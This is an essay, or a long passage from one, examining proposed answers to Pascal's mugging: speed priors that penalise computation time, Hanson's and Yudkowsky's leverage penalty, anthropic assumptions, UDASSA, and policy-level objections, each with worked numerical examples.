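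One commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell because it has a strange requirement. You have to assign a probability to a hypothesis on the assumption that it is meaningful, before you know whether it is. That seems a fair criticism of the theorem as a claim about all rational agents. But it doesn't help anyone whose prior depends only on simplicity, because you can measure a program's length whether or not the program ever stops.

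A prior that penalizes running time, such as a speed prior, can escape in the same way. The longest running time among the first *x* programs that halt also grows faster than every computable function of *x*, so dividing each program's weight by its running time leaves the weights with no positive computable lower bound. If a program also needs at least one step per unit of payoff, this division is enough to make the expected payoff converge.

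The hypothesis that a stranger will save 3↑↑↑3 lives is barely more complex than the hypothesis that he will save a thousand, so simplicity alone does not justify treating it as vastly less probable. One possible reason to do so would be a leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's probability as more people's fates rest on your decision.

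## Penalising hypotheses that need vast computation

A program that creates 3↑↑↑3 lives can be short, but it has to run for a very long time. If a prior penalised a program's running time as well as its length, a larger promise would receive less credence even when its number could be written briefly. Computer scientists had already devised priors of this kind, though for a different purpose.

### Counting steps as well as bits

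In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general method for solving search problems. The measure of complexity that goes with it charges a program for its time as well as its length. The Levin complexity of a string *x* is

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of *l* + log₂ *t* among the programs that output *x*,

where *l* is the program's length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps therefore has a cost of 120. The logarithm may look lenient, but a program that takes at least a googolplex steps pays about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits for them. That is as much as the price test requires for a promise of a googolplex lives.

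Levin's method tries all programs at once and gives shorter ones more time. In phase *i*, a program of *l* bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Jürgen Schmidhuber adapted this into a procedure that produces every computable string as quickly as that string's fastest program, apart from a constant factor.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the procedure into a prior. He objected that Solomonoff's prior cannot be calculated and can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. Under the speed prior, all the data that would take the optimal procedure more than *t* steps to compute have a total probability of about 1/*t*. This is because each phase of the procedure takes roughly twice as many steps as the one before, and Schmidhuber makes it half as probable.

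Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a simpler variant that gives each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ/*t*. (Schmidhuber's own prior amounts to 2⁻²ˡ/*t*, up to a constant factor.) A predictor that uses their prior makes few errors on any sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. The number of errors grows only as the logarithm of that length. A computer can approximate the prior as closely as you like, although this may take time doubly exponential in the length of the data. These results concern predicting the next symbol with a prior that a machine can calculate, and they don't involve payoffs.

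### Why the sum converges

Suppose a program of *l* bits creates *N* lives and stops after *t* steps. If each life takes at least one step to simulate, *t* is at least *N*, so the program contributes

*N* × 2⁻ˡ/*t* ≤ 2⁻ˡ

to the expected number of lives. For self-delimiting programs, the terms 2⁻ˡ sum to at most 1, so the contributions of all the programs together also come to at most 1. The weights themselves sum to less than 1, and rescaling them multiplies the total by a fixed amount. A mugger gains nothing from up-arrow notation here, because the argument doesn't depend on how *N* compares with the length of its name.

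That bound applies before you have made any observations. Once the stranger has spoken, you are comparing two hypotheses that both have to account for the street and for what he said. Let *T* be the number of steps that an ordinary world takes, *c* the number of steps per life, and *d* the extra bits needed to describe a stranger with such powers. The odds that he is honest are then

2⁻ᵈ × *T*/(*T* + *cN*),

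and however large *N* is, his promise is worth less than 2⁻ᵈ × *T*/*c* lives. *T*/*c* is the number of lives that one could simulate for the cost of the ordinary world.

Suppose that computing the ordinary world takes 10¹²⁰ steps and computing one life takes 10²⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps a second for eighty years.

| Promised lives | Running time multiplies the odds by | Value of the promise, before the factor 2⁻ᵈ |
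|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | almost exactly 1 | 10¹⁸ lives |
| A googol | 1/100,000 | 10⁹⁵ lives |
| A googolplex | 10⁹⁵ divided by a googolplex | 10⁹⁵ lives |

The computation penalty does nothing to discount a promise of 10¹⁸ lives, because simulating that many adds hardly any computation to simulating a universe. It stops the value of the largest promises from rising further, but a complexity penalty is needed to make that value small enough to ignore. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, you can refuse every offer once *d* reaches 326 bits. Describing a stranger with powers from outside the simulation might well take that many bits, so the two penalties together could justify refusing every offer, which neither does alone.

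The expected payoff may not converge if a program need not stop. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the longer report behind Schmidhuber's 2002 paper, describes his prior as a guessing procedure. The prize in a St Petersburg game sets the number of steps the computation is allowed. Further coin tosses supply the program, and each bit the machine reads halves the time remaining. As Schmidhuber notes, the expected running time is infinite. A program that creates another life every 10²⁵ steps and never stops by itself therefore gives an infinite expected number of lives, even though the prior fully penalises its running time. The chance that such a history reaches step *t* falls as 1/*t*, which is just too slow for the expectation to be finite. Dividing by *t*^1.1 instead would make it finite.

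### Payoffs that cost too few steps

The argument for convergence requires payoff to cost computation in proportion, and writing a number down is much quicker than counting up to it. To print 2ᵏ in binary, a program prints a 1 followed by *k* zeros, which takes about *k* steps. The program has to contain *k* itself, which takes about log₂ *k* bits, so 2⁻ˡ is about 1/*k* and the weight 2⁻ˡ/*t* is about 1/*k*². (Marking where *k* ends adds a few bits, which make no difference here.) If the payoff is the number printed, the program contributes

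2ᵏ × 1/*k*² = 2ᵏ/*k*².

This is about 10 when *k* is 10 and about 10²⁶ when *k* is 100. The sum over all *k* diverges, and it would diverge faster if the program could print the expression 3↑↑↑*k* instead of its digits.

Anyone whose payoff is a number they read, such as a score or a bank balance, has this problem. Utility in de Blanc's theorem also depends on what the agent perceives, so if a short printout can stand for an enormous utility, a speed prior does not make the expected utility converge. The penalty seems to work better when the payoff is lives, because a card that reads "3↑↑↑3 happy lives" contains no lives, and a program that simulated them all would need a vast number of steps.

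But instead of promising to affect more people, a mugger could offer to make one person's bliss 2ᵏ times as intense as anything felt before. If a mind could represent the intensity of its own happiness as a binary number, creating that bliss might take only about *k* extra steps. You could reply that a thousand times as much happiness takes something like a thousand times as much brain activity. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about the nature of happiness, and the bound depends on it.

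### A fixed chance of failure at every step

A participant in a forum discussion proposed a harsher penalty. Suppose every step of a computation has a chance of 1/*R* of making the whole thing fail. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps then has a weight of

2⁻ˡ × (1 − 1/*R*)ᵗ.

The weight hardly changes while *t* is far below *R*, but shrinks exponentially once *t* is far above it.

| Running time | Weight compared with a program of *R* steps, dividing by *t* | The same, with a fixed chance of failure |
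|---|---|---|
| 10*R* | 1/10 | 1/8,100 |
| 100*R* | 1/100 | 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1,000*R* | 1/1,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

The expected running time is now *R* steps. If each life takes one step to compute, a promise of *N* lives is worth most when *N* equals *R*, and a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth practically nothing. Endless histories cause no problem either, because the expected running time is finite.

The proposal still fails for printed numbers. Printing 2ᵏ takes about *k* steps, so its contribution is about (2 − 2/*R*)ᵏ/*k*, which grows without limit for any *R* above 2. Preventing this growth would require a chance of failure of at least one half at every step, and then anything as long as an ordinary conversation would almost never finish.

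The proposer saw an advantage in the fact that *R* can depend on evidence. The longer a computer runs without failing, the larger you should expect *R* to be. However, this brings back the milder penalty. Suppose you begin by treating every chance of failure between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then see *T* steps succeed. By Laplace's rule of succession, your credence that the next *N* steps will also succeed is

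(*T* + 1)/(*T* + *N* + 1).

Once *N* is much larger than *T*, this falls only as 1/*N*, and the expected number of further steps is again infinite. The penalty stays exponential only if you are sure from the start that *R* is not enormous.

Schmidhuber reaches a similar conclusion about how long the universe will last. He gives it at most a 2⁻ⁿ chance of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute.

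### Galaxies and quantum mechanics

A penalty on running time also affects what you should believe about the universe. In 2007, Yudkowsky asked whether he should believe the galaxies were tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a program for that would need less space. He also asked whether the universe was probably a coarse simulation of his own mind, which would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics.

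If physics is classical, the speed prior probably still favours programs that simulate the distant galaxies over programs that fake them. Suppose a program that simulates our solar system in detail and fakes the appearance of everything else runs 10²² times as fast as one that simulates every star. Its speed gives it an advantage of 73 bits, or about nine characters of text. But it needs instructions for producing whatever any telescope might show, including exploding stars and the light that bends around distant galaxies, and these would hardly fit into nine characters. Simulating only a single mind would save more, about 316 bits on the figures used above, but that program would have to contain a lifetime of memories, which the larger program generates by running the history of the world.

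Quantum mechanics takes much more computation to simulate. A classical computer generally has to track 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* particles that can each be in two states. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe. No known classical method avoids this exponential growth in general, although nobody has proved that none exists. Simulating 10⁸⁰ particles would take something like 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ steps, so the speed prior penalises the hypothesis by about 10⁸⁰ bits.

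Yudkowsky has argued that a penalty on running speed makes quantum mechanics utterly implausible, whatever evidence you could collect. We can check this by comparing quantum mechanics with a program that just lists everything you have observed. For *n* bits of observations, the list takes up about *n* bits and prints in about *n* steps. A hypothesis that starts 10⁸⁰ bits behind cannot overtake the list until you have observed at least 10⁸⁰ bits. *Pascal's Muggle* estimates that about a megabit a second gets through early visual processing, which comes to some 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits in eighty years. So Yudkowsky's claim is correct for a universe that obeys quantum mechanics throughout.

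The penalty is much smaller for a single experiment. Simulating 300 particles incurs a penalty of about 300 bits, and a careful series of measurements can easily provide that much evidence. So the speed prior lets you believe in quantum mechanics in the laboratory, but gives you reason to think that the world runs on something that needs less computation wherever nobody is measuring. This is another version of the painted backdrop, and here the reduction in the penalty far outweighs the extra bits needed to describe the backdrop.

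The theorems about prediction aren't very reassuring either. Filan and colleagues prove their guarantee for probabilities that a classical program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. They point out that the prior predicts well only if the penalty grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the data. A series of ever larger quantum experiments may break that condition.

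Schmidhuber accepts part of this consequence and treats it as a prediction. He argues that if our universe comes from the speed prior, nothing in it is truly random. A short, fast program must determine when each neutron decays and how the spins of entangled particles turn out, and he encourages physicists to look for the pattern. He concedes that it might be hard to find. For example, the second billion binary digits of π look random, although a very short program computes them.

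Most physicists would rather keep quantum mechanics, but if they do and still count classical steps, they lose their protection against the mugger. Their ordinary world already takes 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ steps, so another googol lives would not noticeably increase the total. This makes *T* in the formula for the odds so large that the cap on a promise rises from 10⁹⁵ lives to roughly 10 to the power 3 × 10⁷⁹. A few hundred bits of complexity will not offset that increase, and the mugger can name such a number in one line.

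### Milder penalties and other machines

One reply is to make the penalty milder. Dividing by the square root of *t* would halve the handicap of quantum mechanics, which still leaves 5 × 10⁷⁹ bits. For a lifetime's evidence to overcome the handicap, you would have to divide by *t* to a power of about 10⁻⁶⁵. But convergence would fail at any power *a* below 1, because a short program of length *l* that creates *N* lives at one step each contributes 2⁻ˡ × *N*^(1−a), which increases with *N*. A mugger could again outweigh your doubts by promising more lives.

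A better reply is to count the steps a quantum computer would need. It can simulate quantum particles without the exponential slowdown, so an ordinary quantum world might take roughly 10¹²⁰ steps. The penalty then no longer rules out either the stars or the laboratory, and the cap on the mugger's promise returns to about 10⁹⁵ lives before the discount for complexity.

This fix works only if a quantum computer cannot produce too much value in too few steps. On Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits whenever a quantum event has several possible outcomes, and *k* two-way splits give 2ᵏ branches. If the people in every branch counted in full, *k* steps could produce 2ᵏ lives, and the sum would diverge as it does for printed numbers. Weighting each branch by its quantum probability avoids this, since those weights sum to 1. That seems a sensible way to count, but it makes the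 fix depend on another assumption about value.

The number of steps needed to compute a universe depends on the machine, even without quantum effects. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown, and Schmidhuber thinks the choice of machine makes no essential difference. A polynomial slowdown matters little for their purposes, but it can be decisive for the mugging. A machine made of small processors that all work at once and spread outwards through three-dimensional space has about *t*³ processors after *t* steps, so it can create a very large number *N* of lives in a time that grows only as the cube root of *N*. If you divide by that time, the value of the promise still rises as *N*^(2/3). Penalising each step of each processor instead would restore the bound, but then you need a reason to count work rather than time.

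Schmidhuber offers a reason for the penalty. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes our universe, perhaps as a by-product of searching for something else. If this programmer has limited resources, he is less likely to run computations that need more of them, so observers should expect to find themselves in a universe that takes little computation. Limited resources make it likely that credence falls as the required computation grows, but they don't fix the rate at 1/*t*.

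The argument also requires that somebody is computing our universe. If nobody is, the number of steps a Turing machine would need to imitate our universe seems to have no bearing on whether it exists. Even if somebody is, Yudkowsky's mugger says that he comes from the world where the computing takes place, and that its laws of physics give him easy access to vast computing power. A prior that penalises his claim for each step of computation assumes that computing power is scarce in that world, which he denies.

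## Setting the prior by how rare great influence is

If 3↑↑↑3 people depend on one person's decision, nearly everyone in that world is a dependant. You would have to be extremely unusual to be the one who decides, and this may be a reason to doubt the mugger's offer whatever you think of his honesty. He can say that computing power is plentiful where he comes from, and nothing in your experience contradicts him. But however many people his world could hold, most of them could not be in charge of all the rest.

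### Hanson's comment

The idea comes from a comment by the economist Robin Hanson under Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Hanson suggested assuming that outcomes in which many people get hurt have a low correlation with what a random person claims he can bring about. Yudkowsky at first took this as a proposal to arbitrarily lower the probability of any hypothesis in which many people get hurt. After another commenter, Michael Vassar, called the point "fairly trivially provable", Yudkowsky looked for the proof and found it in the fact that 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

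This proof supports a stronger proposal than Hanson's. His suggestion left the prior alone, but the proof is about what people can do, so it affects the prior. LessWrong's wiki page on the mugging gives the later form of the proposal, which penalises any hypothesis that puts us in a surprisingly unique position to affect many people who cannot affect us in the same way. Only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 can hold such a position over all the others, so the prior falls by about as much as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky named this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he calls Hanson's rationale by far the best he has heard.

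### Counting who is in charge

Take a world with *N* people, and let a person's leverage be the number of people whose fate is in his sole charge. Suppose that no one's fate is in the sole charge of more than *k* agents. Now list every pair of an agent and a person in his charge. Each person appears in at most *k* pairs as the one who depends on somebody, so the list has at most *kN* entries. Its length is also the sum of everyone's leverage. Dividing by *N* gives

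average leverage ≤ *k*.

If a fraction *f* of the people each have leverage of at least *X*, they account for at least *fNX* entries on their own. That cannot exceed *kN*, so

chance that a randomly chosen agent has leverage of *X* or more ≤ *k*/*X*.

In a world of a million people with one absolute ruler, the ruler has a leverage of a million and everyone else has none. If a thousand governors each rule a thousand people instead, each governor has a leverage of a thousand. The average is 1 in both worlds, and no way of distributing control can give everyone a lot of it.

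Yudkowsky sets *k* at 100. He counts someone as solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes leading to it includes at most ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for the same event. He also supposes that at most ten decisions in a person's life are important enough to determine how that life turns out. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at most 100/*X* of being solely responsible for the fate of *X* people. The exact figure hardly matters, but *k* has to be at least 2 for a mugging, because the mugger could save those people without your money, so their fate depends on the mugger as well as on you.

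The limit depends on what "sole charge" means. If each of *N* people has a button that kills everyone, *N* agents seem to control each person's fate, and the average leverage is *N*. But your restraint saves people only if everyone else also holds back. If the others decide independently and each has even a small chance of pressing, your choice will almost never change the outcome in a large world. Yudkowsky's limit of ten weighty decisions rules out such cases.

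A probability of *k*/*X* would not be low enough by itself to keep the expected payoff finite. In the St Petersburg game, the probability of winning at least a given amount falls in proportion to that amount, yet the expected payoff is infinite. But the count also limits the average leverage. If that average is at most *k* in every finite world, and you regard yourself as a random member of whichever world is real, your expected leverage before you look at any evidence is at most *k*, however you divide your credence among the worlds.

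### Which inhabitant you are

So far this is arithmetic about populations. To turn it into a prior, you need what philosophers call the *self-sampling assumption*. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* summarises it as the rule that you should reason as though you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among.

Suppose that a world of *N* people has a prior weight of *w*(*N*), and that exactly one person in each world has your evidence. He stands in an alley, and a stranger has just made him an offer that concerns everyone else. On the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being that person in a world of *N* people is 1/*N*, so after taking account of who you are, the weight of the world is proportional to

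*w*(*N*)/*N*.

This is the leverage penalty. The main alternative is the *self-indication assumption*, which says that your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. A world of *N* people then starts with a weight of *N* × *w*(*N*). Your chance of being the person in the alley is still 1/*N*, so the weight becomes

*N* × *w*(*N*) × 1/*N* = *w*(*N*),

and the penalty has gone.

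A smaller case shows the disagreement more clearly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to create a world of 10 people or a world of 1,000. In either world, one person gets a button that controls what happens to everyone, including that person. You have the button. With self-sampling, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are in the small world, because your chance of getting the button was 1 in 10 there and 1 in 1,000 in the large world. Your expected leverage is about 20 people. With self-indication, the two worlds are equally likely, and your expected leverage is 505 people.

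Both answers are consistent with the count. The two worlds have 1,010 people between them. Their average leverage is exactly 1, and the chance of picking the person who controls a thousand at random is less than 1 in 1,000. But two of these people hold buttons, and one of those two is in the large world. The count shows that great power over others is rare, but it doesn't determine how much power you probably hold once you know that you are one of the few who have any, which is what the mugger's victim has to judge.

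Suppose the world contains 100 billion people if the mugger is lying and *N* more if he is honest. The 100 billion is Yudkowsky's rough figure for everyone who has lived so far. Self-sampling multiplies the odds that the mugger is honest by 10¹¹/(10¹¹ + *N*), while self-indication leaves them unchanged.

| Promised lives | Self-sampling multiplies the odds by | Value of the promise with self-sampling | Value with self-indication |
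|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1/2 | 5 × 10¹⁰ lives | 10¹¹ lives |
| 10¹⁸ | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10¹¹ lives | 10¹⁸ lives |
| A googol | 10⁻⁸⁹ | 10¹¹ lives | a googol lives |

These values leave out the discount for the complexity of the mugger's story. Before that discount, self-sampling caps the value of any promise at 100 billion lives. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, you can refuse every offer once the story takes 47 more bits to describe than the ordinary explanation, compared with 326 under the penalty on computing steps. The leverage penalty also takes effect at much smaller promises. It reduces the odds on 10¹⁸ lives ten-million-fold, where the computing penalty did nothing. But if the ordinary world has more people than you thought, the cap rises with their number.

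*Anthropics without Reference Classes* mentions the *doomsday argument* as a possible drawback of self-sampling. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total, and you are roughly the hundred-billionth. Exactly one person has your place in the order under either hypothesis, so dividing by *N* makes the smaller total a thousand times more probable than the larger, which implies that humanity will probably end fairly soon. Many people think something must be wrong with this argument because it forecasts the future of a species from little more than a birth number. Refusing the mugger because of *w*(*N*)/*N* relies on the same division.

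Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument, but it gives a cosmologist who can't decide between two theories a strange reason to choose. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many people with exactly his evidence as the other does, he should be almost certain it is true without making any new observations. Self-indication may also fail to give any probabilities. Under a simplicity prior, the expected number of people just like you is infinite, because some short programs generate enormous populations of them. The weights then have no finite total, so you can't turn them into probabilities.

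An argument from betting should worry people who want the leverage penalty. Suppose a coin flip determines whether one person or two are created, and everyone who exists may bet that there are two. Each winner gains a dollar, and each loser pays some stake. If there are two people, they gain two dollars in total. If there is only one, that person loses one stake. Someone who cares equally about everybody's money should therefore want people to accept any stake below two dollars. You would bet the same way if your credence in two people were 2/3, which is the credence self-indication implies. The mugging is persuasive only to somebody who thinks a second life matters as much as the first, and that person seems to have a reason to bet in a way that removes the penalty.

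The argument isn't decisive, because how you should bet on behalf of a group may differ from what you should believe. But defenders of the penalty then have to explain why the mugger's victim, whose decision also concerns a group's welfare, should follow the rule for belief rather than the rule for betting.

### Why the penalty needs a partner

Yudkowsky does not want to use the leverage penalty alone, because a credence of exactly 1/*N* has the two faults described earlier. The mugger can get around it by lowering his price, and the credences for all the possible numbers of lives add up to infinity.

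The formula *w*(*N*)/*N* shows where this total goes wrong. Dividing by *N* says how much to mark down each world, but you also need a weight for the world before the markdown. If each world has one person with leverage *N*, it contributes

*N* × *w*(*N*)/*N* = *w*(*N*)

to the expected leverage. A flat credence of 1/*N* amounts to giving every world the same *w*, and those weights can't sum to 1. Once they do sum to 1, so do the contributions. Any proper distribution over worlds would do for convergence. A simplicity prior is a natural candidate because it has support of its own, and it also takes the mugger's promise below its price if his story is complicated enough.

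A prior based only on simplicity fails because a few symbols can describe a huge population. A leverage penalty corrects for this, but simplicity must still supply the starting weights. The combination assumes nothing about how long it takes to compute a life, so quantum mechanics isn't a problem for it.

Yudkowsky then asks what the world would have to be like for the combined penalty to match real frequencies, not just describe a convenient state of uncertainty. He borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. Each world gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to its weight under the simplicity prior, and its inhabitants share that fluid. He chose the silly name to show that he considers himself confused about the subject.

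Suppose one world has a 100-bit program and a thousand inhabitants, and another has a 110-bit program and a million inhabitants. The second world gets about a thousandth as much fluid as the first and divides it among a thousand times as many people, so each gets about a millionth as much. If your chance of being someone is proportional to their share, the result is the combined penalty. The total over all worlds is finite, as long as each has finitely many inhabitants or some rule for dividing a finite amount among infinitely many. Yudkowsky thinks this isn't entirely implausible, since quantum mechanics also seems to divide a fixed total among branches of the world.

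That shows the two penalties are consistent with each other, which was his question, but it is much weaker evidence that they are true. The quantum analogy concerns branches that come from one earlier state, whereas the mugger's 3↑↑↑3 people need not have split off from anyone. On the fluid picture, you would become less real if a distant civilisation had more children, even though your experiences would stay the same.

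The fluid could measure either how likely you are to be a given person or how much a given person's life counts. Only the first reading makes the mugger's promise less credible. On the second, your credence in his world stays at *w*(*N*), but each of its *N* lives is worth only 1/*N*, so saving all of them is worth 1. The expected value is *w*(*N*) on either reading, and applying both discounts would count the same penalty twice.

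Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had proposed something close to the second reading in the comments on the 2007 post. He suggested valuing people less the more information it takes to specify both their universe and their location in it. The total value of all the people a program creates then cannot exceed the program's prior probability. Yudkowsky asked whether his own value was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate, and whether he could raise it by putting a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai answered that expansion lowers everyone's value by the same factor, and that the arrow would raise his neighbours' value almost as much. He agreed that the arrow was the more serious problem, and said he was sceptical of his own proposal.

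### Giving every observer an address

Dai had already worked on a related theory that applies the simplicity prior to observers as well as to worlds. It goes by the name UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", and he has since given it up. On the usual way of picturing it, a program first generates a world and then picks out one observer's experiences from it. If the first part takes *W* bits and the second takes *A* bits, the observer's weight is

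2⁻⁽ᵂ⁺ᴬ⁾.

We can call the second part the observer's address. Among *N* people, a typical address takes at least about log₂ *N* bits, so a typical inhabitant has a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵂ/*N*, or a little less. This single rule therefore seems to yield both penalties. Unlike an equal division, it can also give every member of an infinite population a positive weight.

But you may not be typical. Suppose specifying your location in the ordinary world takes 200 bits, and the mugger's world is the ordinary world with *N* more people somewhere else. The same 200 bits may well be enough to specify your location there. The extra people lower your weight only if they make you harder to locate, for instance because our world is one of *N* similar simulations and the program has to specify which one.

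Worse, the position the mugger describes could serve as an address, because "the person on whom the most others depend" is a short description however many others there are. If it takes 50 bits to write as a program, the person with the greatest leverage in a world of *N* people gets at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of that world's weight. The weighted average leverage is then at least *N* × 2⁻⁵⁰, which grows without limit as *N* grows. The counting argument worked because everyone had an equal chance of being drawn, but here some people are easier to pick out than others, and powerful people may be among the easiest.

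Unequal weights are odd even when nobody has any power. Imagine a million people with identical experiences in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and suppose each person's shortest address is their room number. In the code used earlier to mark where a number ends, writing a million takes 32 bits and writing 1 takes five. The weights would then make each person 2²⁷ times as confident of being in room 1 as of being in the last room. Everyone would be about 53 percent sure of being in room 1, although 999,999 of them are in other rooms.

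Supporters can fairly reply that the shortest address is unlikely to be a room number. But no one knows what the shortest address is, and it depends on the programming language. Some ways of picking out an observer would reproduce self-sampling, while others would give something more like self-indication. So it is premature to say that UDASSA implies a leverage penalty, although someone who already believes in the penalty can probably find a version of UDASSA that implies it.

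### Offers that affect nobody else

Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ more happy days of life. No one else's fate depends on whether Pascal hands over his wallet, so he has no leverage over other people and the penalty, as stated, does not apply.

The usual fix is to count moments of experience instead of people. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* describes Bostrom's version, in which you reason as if you were a random *observer-moment*, a short stretch of some observer's life. If Pascal really had 10¹⁸ days ahead of him, nearly all his days would come after the day he met the mugger, so it would be surprising to find that today was that day.

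With rough numbers, the repair just about works. A hundred billion people who live 10,000 days each have about 10¹⁵ days between them. Adding 10¹⁸ more makes any particular day about a thousand times less likely to be the one you are experiencing. Suppose Pascal hasn't yet allowed for this in his credence of 10⁻¹⁶. Doing so reduces the offer's expected value from 100 days to about a tenth of a day, which is less than the wallet is worth to him. A bigger promise can't change his mind, because the expected value never rises above 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁶ days, or one tenth. But if the ordinary world contains a hundred times as many days, perhaps because humanity has a long future, the cap is 10 days and he should pay.

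Counting days doesn't address every kind of payoff. The mugger could promise a single moment of unimaginably intense bliss, which adds only one moment to the total. Commenters on the 2007 post had already recommended replacing the 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths with 3↑↑↑↑3 units of whatever you consider bad, so that no answer could rely on the number of people, as the counting argument does. To extend the argument to these payoffs, you would need a reason to think that great value always comes in many separate pieces, each of which you might have been.

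Self-sampling also fails to lower the odds when those you could save fall outside your reference class. If the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 mice, and you don't think you could have been a mouse, the mice do not enlarge the group from which you are a random draw, so the odds stay the same however much you care about mice. Yudkowsky's most general version avoids this by replacing observers with nodes in a finite network of causes. On this version, a random node has at most a 100/*X* chance of being in a unique position with respect to *X* other nodes. The mice now count, but it is hard to see why you should think of yourself as a random node when most nodes are nothing like a mind.

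### Worlds without end

The count fails in an infinite world, where great influence need not be rare because there are always more people to be in charge of. Suppose the inhabitants are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with person 1 in charge of persons 1 to 10, person 2 in charge of persons 11 to 20, and so on. Exactly one agent is in charge of each person's fate, so *k* is 1, yet everyone has a leverage of 10. The same arrangement works with 3↑↑↑3 in place of 10.

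Yudkowsky first responds that if the problem arises only when you introduce infinity, infinity may be at fault. This is less reassuring because we don't know that the universe is finite. He also suggests dividing a finite amount of reality-fluid unequally among the infinitely many inhabitants.

Suppose that person 1 has half of the fluid, person 2 a quarter, person 3 an eighth, and so on. Person 1 is then in charge of people who together have 99.9 percent of the fluid, person 2 of people who have about 0.1 percent, and everyone after that of people who have almost none. If you add up the shares of the people in everyone's charge, the total is 1, as it would be in a finite world. So the counting argument works again, provided that you measure leverage by shares of fluid rather than number of lives. This also limits what a mugger can offer. If your own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, nobody can offer to save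 people whose combined share is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times yours, because that is all the fluid there is.

But each place's share depended entirely on its number, and the numbering was arbitrary. In an infinite universe that looks much the same everywhere, there is no more reason to start numbering at one place than at another. If the shares are not a physical fact, choosing them means deciding to care more about some people than others because of where they come on a list.

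### Choosing for all your copies at once

One critic of the leverage penalty, writing on LessWrong, argues that you should choose the policy that would have the best consequences if everyone in your position followed it, rather than work out who you probably are. The critic imagines a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A being with vast powers, disguised as an ordinary man and offering no proof, approaches one copy and will kill all the others unless that copy pays. None of the others ever meets or hallucinates anyone like him.

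This world is very improbable, but the hypothesis is only that one special copy exists and that all the copies will do whatever you would do. It doesn't require you to be the special copy, so the counting argument doesn't lower its probability to 1/3↑↑↑3. A policy of paying would save 3↑↑↑3 lives in that world, so it appears to be worth far more than five dollars.

Readers replied that the critic had left out a more probable world of the same size, with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you and the usual number of liars, but no such beings. Suppose a liar approaches one copy in 10 billion, and that five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life. In that world, a policy of paying would lose 3↑↑↑3 × 10⁻¹³ lives that the money could have saved. The policy is bad overall if the world with the real being is less than 10⁻¹³ times as probable as the world with the liars. An extra 44 bits of complexity would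 be enough to make it that improbable. The reply needs no leverage penalty because it relies only on the fact that a universe large enough to hold such stakes has room for a correspondingly large number of mistakes.

The critic accepted the reply and then extended the list with a world that has (3↑↑↑3)² copies of you. In that world, 3↑↑↑3 of the copies meet a being who really does control whether 3↑↑↑3 other people live, and the rest meet nobody, not even a liar. A policy of paying now saves (3↑↑↑3)² lives, which far outweighs the loss to liars in the smaller world. A defender of the penalty will bring up a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies and only liars, the critic will answer with (3↑↑↑3)³ copies, and so on. Each world takes only a few more bits to describe than the one before but has 3↑↑↑3 times as much at stake, so the better policy depends on where the list stops. The critic compares this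 to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1, and concludes that equal concern for every life recommends neither paying nor refusing.

Self-sampling avoids the regress because it uses the fraction of copies that have great influence, not their total number. In the world of (3↑↑↑3)² copies, one copy in 3↑↑↑3 has power over 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the average leverage is 1, as in the first world. The critic adds up totals, as self-indication does, so the objection is tied to the earlier dispute. It still makes the penalty harder to defend, because if you care about the total number of lives saved, it seems natural to compare policies by the totals they save, and then the sums diverge again.

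### How much a whole universe is worth

The leverage penalty lowers the probability that a great deal depends on *you*. It doesn't address how much a vast universe matters, which another contributor to the LessWrong discussions thinks is the real difficulty.

If it is possible for one decision to affect 3↑↑↑3 people, it is presumably also possible for 3↑↑↑3 people to live ordinary lives and make ordinary decisions. Suppose that in every world, one inhabitant in a billion is in exactly your situation and thinks as you do. Your chance of being in that situation is 1 in a billion whatever the size of the world, so self-sampling gives no reason to think small worlds more likely. When you decide what to have for lunch, a billionth of the population makes the same decision. If you count all those lunches as consequences of your decision, the stakes grow in proportion to *N* while the weight stays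 at *w*(*N*), and under a simplicity prior the sum of *N* × *w*(*N*) is infinite.

You could avoid this by counting only what you yourself cause, which is one lunch. That is a respectable view about decisions, but it means the penalty protects you only if you also don't take credit for what your duplicates do, which is a separate question. The button example similarly assumed that the others decided independently. If everyone with a button reasons exactly alike, each person's choice determines what happens to everyone, and great influence is not rare.

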